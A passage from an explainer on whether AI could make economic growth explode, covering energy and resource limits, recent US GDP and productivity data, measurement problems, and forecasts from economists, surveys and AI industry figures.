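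Unlimited thinking would probably also change which experiments people needed to do. Researchers waste many experiments on bad ideas, and better predictions could replace some of the rest. Robots could also run more experiments at once. But neither would let researchers finish a ten-year study of ageing in a month. Jones describes a different bottleneck. Computers can calculate extremely quickly, but people still have to decide which hypothesis to test. Better AI could remove this bottleneck because the decision is cognitive work, but it cannot remove the time a cell takes to divide.

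Some fields depend on experiments more than others. Mathematics needs almost none, while experiments in software research need computing power and those in medicine often need patients. Slow experiments are therefore a better reason to expect uneven progress than slow progress everywhere. Fields that depend on slow experiments could still hold back total output if their products were essential and hard to replace.

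### Land, energy and physical limits

Land and raw materials could also become weak links. Their owners receive less than 5% of income, but even a factor with a small share can limit growth, depending on σ. If natural resources stay fixed while everything else becomes unlimited, a 5% share means output can at most double if σ is 0.2 and rise at most 20-fold if σ is 0.5. If σ is 1 or more, there is no limit. At 30% annual growth, a 20-fold rise takes about 11 years.

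History is mildly reassuring about natural resources. Land became much less important to the economy as farming improved. If people had been unable to do more with each hectare or tonne of ore, resource owners would have received a growing share of income as everything else became more plentiful. Unlike the supply of land, the supply of energy can also grow, because people can build more power stations and solar panels. But building them takes time, and a world economy that doubled every 2.6 years would need new mines, power lines and factories at a pace that no large country has ever managed. Bayesian Investor, who expects very fast growth, thinks energy will be one of the main bottlenecks after 2030.

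Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who raise such limits rarely say how much growth those limits would allow. *GATE* is more explicit in that it lets users include a fixed input such as land, and accounts for energy limits and the heat that large amounts of computing would release.

No real economy can become infinite, but a limit on its size doesn't determine how quickly it could grow to that size. The Earth receives about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, and people use about 20 terawatts of energy from all sources. If energy use grew in line with output, it would equal the sunlight Earth receives after 13 more doublings. That would take about 300 years at 3% annual growth and about 35 years at 30%.

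Waste heat would cause serious trouble much earlier, but more efficient machines would allow further growth with the same energy. If the practical limit is a hundredth as high, at 87 times present energy use, growth of 3% a year would reach it in about 150 years and growth of 30% a year in about 17. In both cases the economy would then be 87 times its present size.

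## Has growth sped up since AI came into wide use?

American output per hour of work has grown faster since 2019 than in the twelve years before, but only at about its average rate since 1947. World output is growing at close to its average rate since 2008. ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI into wide use, appeared in November 2022, so the record is still short.

AI can raise growth in two ways. Companies spend on data centres and chips, which adds to GDP while they are building. People can also use AI to produce more in each hour, which matters much more in the long run. The spending already shows in the national accounts, but the effect on productivity is hard to separate from the other things that change it from year to year.

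### Output in the United States

U.S. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). At that rate the economy would double in 16 years. At the second quarter's rate of 2.2%, doubling would take twice as long. The table also shows earlier quarters, with the figures for most of 2025 taken from a chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026).

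| Quarter | Growth at an annual rate | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | 0.1% | about 690 years |
| Second, 2025 | 4.0% | 18 years |
| Third, 2025 (January 2026 estimate) | 4.4% | 16 years |
| Fourth, 2025 | 0.2% | about 350 years |
| First, 2026 | 2.5% | 28 years |
| Second, 2026 | 2.2% | 32 years |
| Third, 2026 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Average of the last four quarters | 2.3% | 31 years |

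An annual rate is the growth that would result if output kept up the quarter's pace for a full year. Output actually rose by 1.1% in the third quarter, according to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026). Converting this to an annual rate makes any error about four times as large. The Bureau first estimated an annual rate of 3.4%, which implies a doubling time of 21 years. It later raised its estimate of the quarter's output by only about 0.2%, but this cut the doubling time by more than four years.

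The second quarter's figure changed even more in relative terms. In *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026), the Bureau raised it from 1.5% to 2.2%, which shortened the doubling time from 47 years to 32.

Growth in one quarter is a poor guide to growth in the next, even when the figure is accurate. In January 2026 the Bureau put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 4.4%, in *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate)* (2026). Growth then almost stopped in the fourth quarter, partly because the federal government shut down for six weeks. The Bureau has apparently lowered the 4.4% figure since, because the Chinese-language report *US Third-Quarter GDP Growth Revised Sharply Up to 4.3%* (Niu, 2026) describes the 4.3% growth in the third quarter of 2026 as the fastest since late 2023.

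The latest quarter's strong growth is probably real. The Bureau also adds up everybody's income, which should equal total output because every purchase is income for somebody. After inflation, this total grew by 4.4%. But growth over the last four quarters averaged only 2.3%, below the average of 3.1% since 1947 reported in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). Late-November estimates put fourth-quarter growth at 2.9%, according to Chinn's *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (2026).

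### Output per hour

GDP also depends on how many hours people work, so labour productivity is a better place to look for an effect of AI. The next table uses figures for businesses outside farming from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

| Period | Yearly growth in output per hour | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026, first estimate | 3.6% | 20 years |
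| Third quarter of 2026, revised | 4.9% | 14 years |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% | 29 years |
| Since the end of 2019 | 2.3% | 30 years |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% | 47 years |
| Since 1947 | 2.2% | 32 years |

Productivity growth has clearly recovered from the weak period after the 2008 financial crisis. If it had stayed at 1.5% a year after 2019, output per hour would now be about 5% lower. But it has only returned to its long-run average, and nearly three of the seven years since 2019 came before ChatGPT was released.

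The latest quarter's productivity growth of 4.9% is the highest since 2020. It equals the growth in output because hours worked did not change. Companies often meet a sudden rise in demand with their existing staff and hire later, which raises output per hour for a while.

Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% over the year and has grown by only 0.3% a year since 2019. At corporations outside finance, productivity rose by 5.0% over the year, compared with 2.4% for business as a whole. The 5.0% figure looks implausibly high. If these corporations produce about two thirds of business output, productivity in the remaining third must have fallen by nearly 3%. The gap may arise because statisticians measure output differently for these corporations than for business as a whole.

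Workers' share of business output also fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Nordhaus looked for a rising capital share as one sign of an approaching singularity, so the fall is in the direction his theory predicts. However, profits per unit of output at non-financial corporations rose by 18.7% over the year, and profits can rise this fast for many reasons unrelated to automation.

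### The world economy

World growth has not risen. The IMF expects 3.1% in 2026, according to Xinhua, which is slightly below the average since 2008.

AI has affected which countries grow. The IMF expects growth of 3.3% in South Korea, which sells memory chips to data centres, and 1.1% in the euro area (Hou 2026, *IMF Expects Global Growth to Slow to 3.1%*, Yicai, in Chinese). 32 economies now account for 95% of world growth, compared with 54 in the IMF's April outlook. The war in the Middle East has also raised energy prices and slowed many countries that import oil and gas. World growth might have been lower without the AI boom, so a steady total does not show that AI had no effect.

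### Spending on data centres and chips

*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a report by the American president's Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that AI investment raised GDP at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025, not counting any productivity gains from using AI. The report also promotes the administration's AI policy, but a simple calculation gives about the same number.

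American investment in information-processing equipment and software grew at an annual rate of 28% during those six months. It makes up a quarter of all private investment, or roughly 4.5% of GDP. Multiplying its share by its growth rate gives

0.045 × 28% = 1.3 percentage points.

This is an upper estimate of what AI added, because the category includes ordinary laptops and accounting software that companies would have bought anyway. The category grew by 5.5% in 2024. The same growth in 2025 would have contributed about 0.25 percentage points, which leaves about one point for the AI boom.

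The calculation also leaves out imports. Suppose a company building a data centre spends $6 billion on servers from Asia and $4 billion on American workers and equipment. Investment rises by $10 billion, but GDP rises by only $4 billion, because statisticians subtract the servers, which were produced abroad. If imports supplied half of the extra equipment and software in early 2025, the boom added about half a percentage point to growth instead of one.

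No comparable estimate separates AI imports from other imports in 2026, but the amounts are large. Niu reports that business investment in equipment grew at an annual rate of 21.8% in the third quarter, and investment in software, research and similar products grew by 13.6%. Trade subtracted 3.21 percentage points from GDP growth in the same quarter, and rising imports accounted for about 2.6 of those points. Some of those imports were consumer goods, so the 2.6 points is not a measure of AI imports. Even so, the economist James Hamilton describes AI's net contribution as "more modest" than the investment figures suggest in an October post on Econbrowser, because companies imported so much of what they bought.

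Investment can raise growth only while it keeps increasing. If spending on AI rises from 2% to 3% of GDP in a year, it adds about one point to that year's growth, less imports. If it then stays at 3%, it adds almost nothing, and if it returns to 2%, it would subtract about a point. The Council compares the AI boom to railway building, which rose from 0.2% of American GDP in 1830 to a peak of 2.6% in 1854. But those figures are shares of GDP, while the 1.3% is a contribution to growth. Railway building's rise of 2.4 points over 24 years added an average of only 0.1 points a year to growth. Railways helped the economy far more through the trade they made possible than through the work of laying track.

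Hou reports that the IMF also describes AI as a boost to demand so far, and says it is not yet clear whether higher productivity will turn this into a lasting increase in what economies can produce.

### From faster tasks to national productivity

Experiments often find that AI makes people much faster at particular tasks. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. The agents solved 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced gained the most. But customer-service staff make up only about 2% of American workers. If all of them became 15% more productive, the result would be a one-time rise of about 0.3% in national productivity.

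For *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) asked American workers in late 2024 how much time AI had saved them. Users reported saving 5.4% of their working hours. Averaged over all workers, including non-users, the saving was 1.4%, which the economists estimated would raise national productivity by 1.1%. US productivity has risen more since 2019 than it would have at 1.5% a year, and the estimated gain from AI equals about a fifth of that extra growth. AI can do much more now than it could in 2024, so its share is probably larger today.

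However, people can be badly wrong about how much time they save. In a 2025 experiment, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks done by 16 experienced programmers. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. Early-2025 tools were far weaker than today's, so we can infer little from the slowdown about programming now. The programmers' misjudgment is a better reason for caution, because most national figures rely on similar self-estimates.

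Saving time also doesn't necessarily raise output. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful. Users saved about 3% of their time on average, but a comparison of the workers' official pay and employment records found no effect on earnings or hours larger than 1%. Workers may have used the saved time to check the AI's answers, do tasks of little value or work more slowly.

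Companies had noticed little effect from AI by early 2026. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their companies used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

The standard way to turn such findings into a national figure is to multiply two numbers:

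gain in productivity = share of the economy's tasks affected × average saving on those tasks

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) assumes that AI will affect tasks worth 4.6% of GDP within ten years and cut their cost by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade. The Council lists Acemoglu's estimate of the effect on GDP, including extra investment, as 0.9% to 1.6% over the same period. That would add less than 0.2 percentage points to annual growth.

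Acemoglu was estimating the benefits of using AI, whereas a data centre counts towards GDP when a company builds it, even if nobody ever uses it. The 1.3% contribution from AI investment therefore does not rule out the lowest estimates, although the Council argues that it seems to.

A better objection to the low estimate is that the 4.6% and the 14% rest on studies of AI from 2023 or earlier, when models could complete only short tasks. If AI cut costs by 30% in tasks worth 30% of GDP, the same formula would give a gain of 9%, which would add nearly a percentage point a year to productivity growth over ten years. The formula also leaves out new products and faster research, the main sources of acceleration in the theories described earlier. The studies from 2024 and 2025 are therefore reasonable evidence that AI had contributed little by then, but weak evidence about how much agents that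 can work for a day or more will contribute.

### What else could explain the recent rise?

Several other things raised growth in the third quarter of 2026. Government spending rose after falling in the second quarter. Hamilton attributes most of the improvement in the first estimate to inventories, which are goods that companies have produced but not yet sold. Companies cannot keep adding to inventories at a rising pace, so this boost is temporary.

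For the year as a whole, the IMF attributes growth to strong consumer spending, government budgets and easy borrowing conditions as well as technology. The United States also exports more energy than it imports, which protected it from the rise in energy prices. Consumer spending is itself partly linked to AI. Wealthy households with large shareholdings accounted for much of the growth in spending, and share prices had risen partly because of enthusiasm for AI companies. The gains from that enthusiasm could disappear if investors changed their minds.

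The longer recovery in productivity also has possible explanations other than AI. The comparison period, 2007 to 2019, includes a severe financial crisis and years of weak investment, so a return to normal would look like an acceleration even without a new technology. The pandemic led many companies to reorganise, and Americans started unusually many businesses afterwards. Both changes began before chatbots were available.

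If AI were the main cause, productivity should have risen most in the industries that use it most. Productivity fell in manufacturing and rose elsewhere, which fits this idea, because chatbots help more in offices than in factories. Figures for output by industry are less clear. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, real estate, information, durable-goods manufacturing and finance contributed most to GDP growth in the second quarter of 2026. Information and finance companies use a lot of AI, but real estate companies have rarely adopted new technology early.

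### How GDP can miss or misdate AI's effects

In 1987 Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Productivity growth picked up about eight years later. The Council of Economic Advisers attributes much of the gain in the 1990s to technology that companies had bought in the 1970s and 1980s. It takes time to learn to use a new tool, and the statistics can exaggerate the delay.

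Suppose a company with 100 employees takes ten of them off their normal work for a year to prepare data and redesign its procedures around AI. It sells 10% less, but its employees work as many hours as before, so measured productivity falls by 10%, because the new procedures are a kind of investment that isn't counted as output. If the company then sells 20% more than it did originally, measured productivity jumps by a third in one year, although the true gain is 20%. Economists call this dip and rebound the productivity J-curve. If many companies are now in the first stage, official figures understate productivity growth and will overstate it later.

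Estevao (2026), in *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, describes a similar problem at AI companies. They often record the cost of training models and refining data as a running expense, although a trained model can earn money for years. Official statistics count some software and research as investment, but they measure data, algorithms and private models poorly. Estevao concludes that GDP can overstate AI's contribution at first, because it includes companies' huge spending on equipment, and understate the wider benefits.

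The equipment also wears out or becomes obsolete quickly. If a company buys $100 billion of chips that last five years, it must spend about $20 billion a year to replace them. GDP counts that spending as output, like any other investment, even though the company ends up with no more chips than before.

Falling prices also make growth harder to measure. If a customer used to pay a translator $100 and now pays $1 for the same translation from an AI model, spending falls by $99. Real output should stay the same, because the customer gets the same service. But statisticians will record this correctly only if their price index shows that translation has become 99% cheaper. If they treat the AI translation as a different product, they will record a fall in output.

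Software accounted for much of the upward revision to third-quarter investment in the latest GDP figures, mainly because the Bureau of Economic Analysis received new data on software prices, IANS reports. Real GDP growth was revised up by 0.9 points, but growth before adjusting for inflation rose by only 0.6, from 5.6% to 6.2%, so about a third of the increase in real growth came from a lower estimate of inflation. An error in software prices could easily be as large as AI's present effect on productivity.

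### How long would an acceleration take to show?

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculated how soon an observer could tell accelerating progress from steady progress. Their model describes AI research, not the economy. New ideas arrive at random moments, and each one improves AI by a fixed percentage. Progress is steady if ideas keep arriving at the same average rate, and accelerating if they arrive faster as AI improves, in which case capability becomes infinite at a finite date.

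The imaginary observer sees each idea as soon as it arrives and knows both the steady rate and the exact acceleration to look for. It must choose between the two cases with at most a 5% chance of error either way. The table gives the results for AI whose capability at first doubles about every 4.5 months. Li and colleagues offer these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

| Improvement from each idea | Ideas needed | Expected time until the decision | Expected time left, as a share of the original total |
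|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 60% |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 33% |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 months | 9% |
| 900% (tenfold) | 5 | 24.9 months | 1% |

If progress comes in many small steps, the observer can recognise the acceleration while most of the time before the singularity still remains. With a few large steps, the observer can recognise it only very late, because luck has such a large effect on when each step happens.

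GDP figures are infrequent and noisy, so they are more like the lower rows. The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how long an acceleration would take to show in them. Suppose growth rises by d percentage points every quarter, and random ups and downs have a standard deviation of s points. After n quarters, growth is nd points above its old rate. The early differences are tiny and the later ones much larger, so the total evidence rises roughly with the cube of n. Keeping both kinds of error at 5% then takes about

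n = 3.2 × (s/d)^(2/3) quarters.

The growth rates for the seven quarters in the first table have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. If we round this up to 2 and assume that growth rises by half a point a year, or 0.125 points a quarter, n is 3.2 × 16^(2/3), or about 20 quarters.

| Growth rises each year by | Time before it shows reliably | Total rise in growth by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 15 years | 1.5 points |
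| 0.25 points | 8 years | 2 points |
| 0.5 points | 5 years | 2.5 points |
| 1 point | 3 years | 3 points |
| 5 points | 1 year | 5 points |

In the slower of Jones and Tonetti's two simulations, growth rises from 2.0% to only 2.3% by 2050. At that pace the acceleration would take about 60 years to show. A sudden change is easier to find if it is large. When growth jumps to a new rate and stays there, the time needed is

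n = (3.29 × s / rise)² quarters.

Confirming a jump in growth from 2% to 3% would take 43 quarters, or about 11 years. Confirming a jump to 4.7%, the growth rate at which the faster simulation starts, would take about six quarters.

In practice, economists would need longer than these formulas imply, because they do not know exactly what growth would have been without AI. Li and colleagues calculate that an observer who did not know the steady rate would probably need about 1.6 times as many observations, or eight years instead of five, although they have not proved this. The seven quarters also include no recession, which can depress growth for several quarters in a row. Economists could detect an effect sooner with data on individual industries, because industries that barely use AI would show what happened without it.

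The United States economy grew 2.3% over the past year. An average of four quarters has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the underlying growth rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 4.3%.

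## What do economists, AI researchers and markets expect?

Most economists expect the American economy to grow by 2% to 4% a year over the next few decades, even if AI improves a lot. Some people at AI companies expect 10% or more within years. The two groups have argued about this since at least 2022 and have barely narrowed their disagreement.

### The range of forecasts

The highest forecasts come from people who work, or used to work, at AI companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in February 2026 that AI could push growth to about 10% to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the coming decade. The economists Moll and Imas quote both forecasts in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) and reply that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the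 next 10 to 15 years. They think 4% to 5% is a more reasonable baseline, though they don't call it a forecast.

Moll and Imas also quote Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher who advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. They take this to mean growth of 100% a year, but the phrase doesn't specify how many doublings. One doubling in the decade would need growth of 7% a year, and three would need 23%.

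Economists' forecasts are mostly much lower. In a survey reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the median forecast for annual growth in the late 2040s was 2.5% among economists and 3% among AI specialists. The economist Gad Levanon expects 3% to 4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, describes three scenarios for 2030, and growth reaches double digits only in the extreme one.

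At the bottom of the range, Acemoglu estimates that AI will add 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, get about ten times as much from the same formula. The table adds both figures to a baseline of 2% growth and leaves out the effect of any extra investment that higher productivity would encourage.

| Forecaster | Date | Region and period | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
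|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | United States, next ten years | 2.1% | 34 years |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | 2025–2026 | United States, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 28 years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 2024 | Developed countries, next ten years | 2.7% | 26 years |
| AI specialists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | 2025–2026 | United States, 2045–2049 | 3.0% | 23 years |
| IMF, reported by Xinhua | October 2026 | World, 2027 | 3.4% | 21 years |
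| Levanon | November 2026 | United States, through 2031 | 3–4% | 18–23 years |
| Moll and Imas | September 2026 | Advanced economies, next 10–15 years | 4–5% | 14–18 years |
| Amodei | February 2026 | Not specified | 10–15% | 5–7 years |
| Extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues | September 2026 | United States, 2030 | 15% | 5 years |
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | Region not specified, coming decade | 30% or more | 2.6 years or less |

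Moll and Imas suggest checking such forecasts by first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that implies. Doubling income in that time takes growth of 4.7% a year, and a tenfold rise takes 16.6%. This is a good check against careless forecasts, but our sense of what is plausible comes from a century of steady growth, and those who forecast much faster growth expect AI to end that pattern.

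The two economists have also bet that American GDP per person will not rise by 15% in any year through 2033. EconoTimes reports that growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession would not make them lose. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against such a year, which would be fair if the chance of one were 20%. If growth peaked at 14%, Moll and Imas would win the bet even though Amodei's forecast would have been right.

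### Why the same formula gives 0.07 and 0.68

The two numbers in Acemoglu's formula, the share of tasks affected and the average saving on them, are each a product of two others. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists all four:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.66% over ten years.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks that AI could help with | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
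| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the value of those tasks | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |

The largest difference is in the first row. Acemoglu relies on a study of which tasks a language model could speed up considerably. Aghion and Bunel prefer a study of the abilities that jobs require, which puts about 60% of American work within AI's reach. Estimates from the other studies they cite range from 18.5% to 68%, so 60% is near the top.

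The 23% comes from research on computer vision, which found that replacing people would pay in only 23% of the suitable tasks at the costs of the time. Acemoglu keeps this share fixed for ten years. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing gets 22% cheaper every year, which raises the share to about 50%. If costs fell by 50% a year, the share would reach about 80%. A rising share is more plausible than a fixed one, partly because better algorithms have also been rapidly reducing the amount of computing that AI needs.

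The estimates of cost savings come from a few experiments. Acemoglu averages a 40% gain for professionals doing writing and analysis with a 14% gain for customer-support staff. Aghion and Bunel add a 56% gain for programmers, which Acemoglu left out because the task was too narrow. Their average of 40% suggests that they also replaced the 14% for customer support with 25%, the gain after a few months' practice.

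Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year when they take the lowest and highest plausible values of every input. Acemoglu's estimate is at the bottom of that range.

Aghion and Bunel also made an estimate by assuming that AI would raise productivity growth as much as earlier technologies did. Productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8% to 3.1% a year when factories reorganised around electricity in the 1920s. In the United States it rose from 1.4% to 2.2% during the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. The same increases today would add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth. But both booms ended, and growth then fell below its earlier rate. Aghion and Bunel likewise expect the gain from automating production to stop once the whole economy has adopted AI.

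Neither calculation includes the automation of research, which Aghion and Bunel think could raise growth permanently by an amount they can't estimate. Nor does either allow for abilities that AI did not have when the studies were done. (They also leave out a possible loss, if a few large companies control data and computing power and keep new competitors out.)

The formula could not produce explosive growth even with much higher inputs. If AI could do every task, were always profitable to use, and cut labour costs to nothing, the first three numbers would all be 100%. Productivity would then rise by labour's share, 57%, over ten years, which is 4.6% a year. The formula is an approximation for small changes, so we can use it to estimate the effects of modest AI, but not to rule out far larger effects from very capable AI.

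Korinek and colleagues start from similar inputs. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, which directly raises productivity by 13.4% over six years. Yet GDP grows by 15% in 2030 alone, so extra investment and faster innovation presumably account for much of the growth. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030.

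Acemoglu's recent comments do not suggest that he has changed his mind. In late 2025 he said that the applications needed for substantial growth "aren't around yet". By October 2026 he was asking whether AI companies were building "distorted intelligence" instead of superintelligence, in posts reprinted in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026).

### What the surveys found

Acemoglu made his remark about applications in reply to a survey that the Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago describes in *AI and Growth*. The centre asked panels of leading American and European economists whether AI would lead to "a substantial increase in the growth rates of real per capita income" over the next ten years. It weighted each answer by the economist's confidence.

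| | American panel | European panel |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 4% | 2% |
| Agree | 42% | 42% |
| Uncertain | 47% | 50% |
| Disagree | 8% | 6% |

The question did not define "substantial". Olivier Blanchard, who agreed, thought it more likely than not that AI would add at least half a percentage point to productivity growth. An extra half point would cut the doubling time of American income from 35 years to 28. An economist could therefore agree with the statement while expecting far slower growth than Amodei has in mind.

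Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Participants spent eight hours on the survey on average. They forecast average American GDP growth for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, then again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

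In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It shortens years of research to months or days, outperforms all freelance programmers and paralegals, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. It does all this as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

| Median forecast | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049 if progress is rapid | Doubling time if progress is rapid |
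|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 20 years |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 13 years |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 18 years |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 16 years |

No group's median growth forecast comes near 10%, even with AI that sounds close to what the high forecasters describe. The economists mostly explained this by slow adoption, pointing out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. In the rapid scenario, they expected AI to assist with only 24% of working hours in 2030. Some also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Korinek and colleagues get much faster growth in their extreme scenario partly because they assume companies use AI for nearly half of cognitive work by 2030.

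The median forecasts leave out a lot of uncertainty. The typical AI specialist gave a 10% chance that growth would exceed 9.3% in the late 2040s if progress is rapid, and some forecast growth well above 10%.

These results have weaknesses. Only 3% of the invited experts completed the survey, and only two of those who did were from the group of Nobel laureates and similarly famous economists. Participants also saw charts of past growth as they answered, which may have pulled their forecasts towards past rates.

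The answers on AI progress also became outdated quickly. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% probability and the slow one 39%. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. By November 2026, METR's time horizon, measured mostly on software tasks, had passed a full day's work. Freelance jobs are messier than METR's tasks, but AI seems to have reached the slow scenario about four years early, at least in programming.

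Later evidence suggests that this has not changed many minds about the economy. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reported a finding from the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped to run the survey, that roughly four in five people in every group expected the world to have changed little by the end of 2030. Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by then under "singularity-like conditions". Starting from about $31 trillion in 2025, this would take growth of 7% a year, or about 5% in real terms if the figure includes 2% inflation, which is well short of explosive growth.

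### Do the two camps disagree about AI or about economics?

In October 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham compared published forecasts of AI's effect on growth. According to Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), almost all economists put the effect below 3% a year, while people close to the AI industry expected much more, in some cases 30%. Cunningham concluded that the two groups disagreed about AI rather than economics. Economists doubted that AI would improve so fast, but largely shared the industry's view of what would follow if it did.

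Different expectations about AI progress explain only a small part of the gap between economists' growth forecasts and Amodei's. When economists were told to assume rapid progress, their median forecast for the late 2040s rose from 2.5% to 3.5%, closing one point of the 7.5-point gap with Amodei's 10%.

Karger and colleagues also reject Cunningham's conclusion based on a statistical breakdown of the economists' forecasts for 2030. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounted for 16% of the total variation, while disagreement about which scenario would occur accounted for only 0.3%. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. This is weaker evidence than the simple comparison of medians, because Cunningham was explaining a gap between two groups and the breakdown covers disagreements among economists, few of whom thought rapid progress likely. The rapid scenario also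 has no upper limit, so two people could both accept it and imagine very different AI.

Moll and Imas are a clearer counterexample. They describe themselves as "extremely bullish on AI" and think that an explosion in its abilities has already begun, yet they reject double-digit growth. They think such growth would require five conditions to be met at the same time. AI must spread quickly through the whole economy, and people must keep spending heavily on whatever it automates. Companies must find buyers and invest enough to supply them. AI must also automate research, and must not cause cyberattacks that destroy much of the gain.

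A list of conditions can make an outcome look less likely than it is. If each of the five conditions had an independent 70% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be only 17%. But the conditions are partly correlated, because AI that could do every job could also do research, and large profits would encourage companies to invest. If the conditions always held or failed together, the chance would be 70%.

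Cunningham's explanation fits AI researchers better. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted a discussion in November between Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress. Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI would speed up its own software development enough to cause runaway improvement within three years, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027, and expected progress to accelerate after that.

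They disagreed mainly about how far AI can improve through software alone, with a fixed supply of computing power. They seem to differ less about what full automation would do to growth. In earlier work with Besiroglu, Erdil gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI could broadly replace human labour.

AI researchers disagree with one another mostly about when AI will be able to do all work. Many economists doubt that even AI that capable would transform growth quickly.

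Discussion has done little to settle either dispute. In a 2022 tournament described by Asterisk, 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. The organisers rewarded people for explaining their reasoning and predicting the other group's answers, but the superforecasters' median fell from 5% to 2.5% while the AI experts' stayed at 25%. In a follow-up, 22 people spent 20 to 80 hours each studying the opposing arguments, and their forecasts did not converge either.

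Asterisk argues that this is because the arguments are weak compared with what people already believed. Suppose both groups saw evidence that was three times as likely in a world heading for explosive growth as in one that was not. The superforecasters should then move from 2.5% to 7%, and the AI experts from 25% to 50%. Both groups would have reasoned correctly, but the gap between them would have grown from 22.5 to about 43 percentage points.

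### What interest rates imply

Bond prices offer a forecast from people with money at stake. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish set out the argument in a 2023 essay and later in the paper *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more. The standard equation is

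r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate and g is expected consumption growth. ρ (rho) measures people's impatience, and θ (theta) measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, growth of 2% a year implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%.

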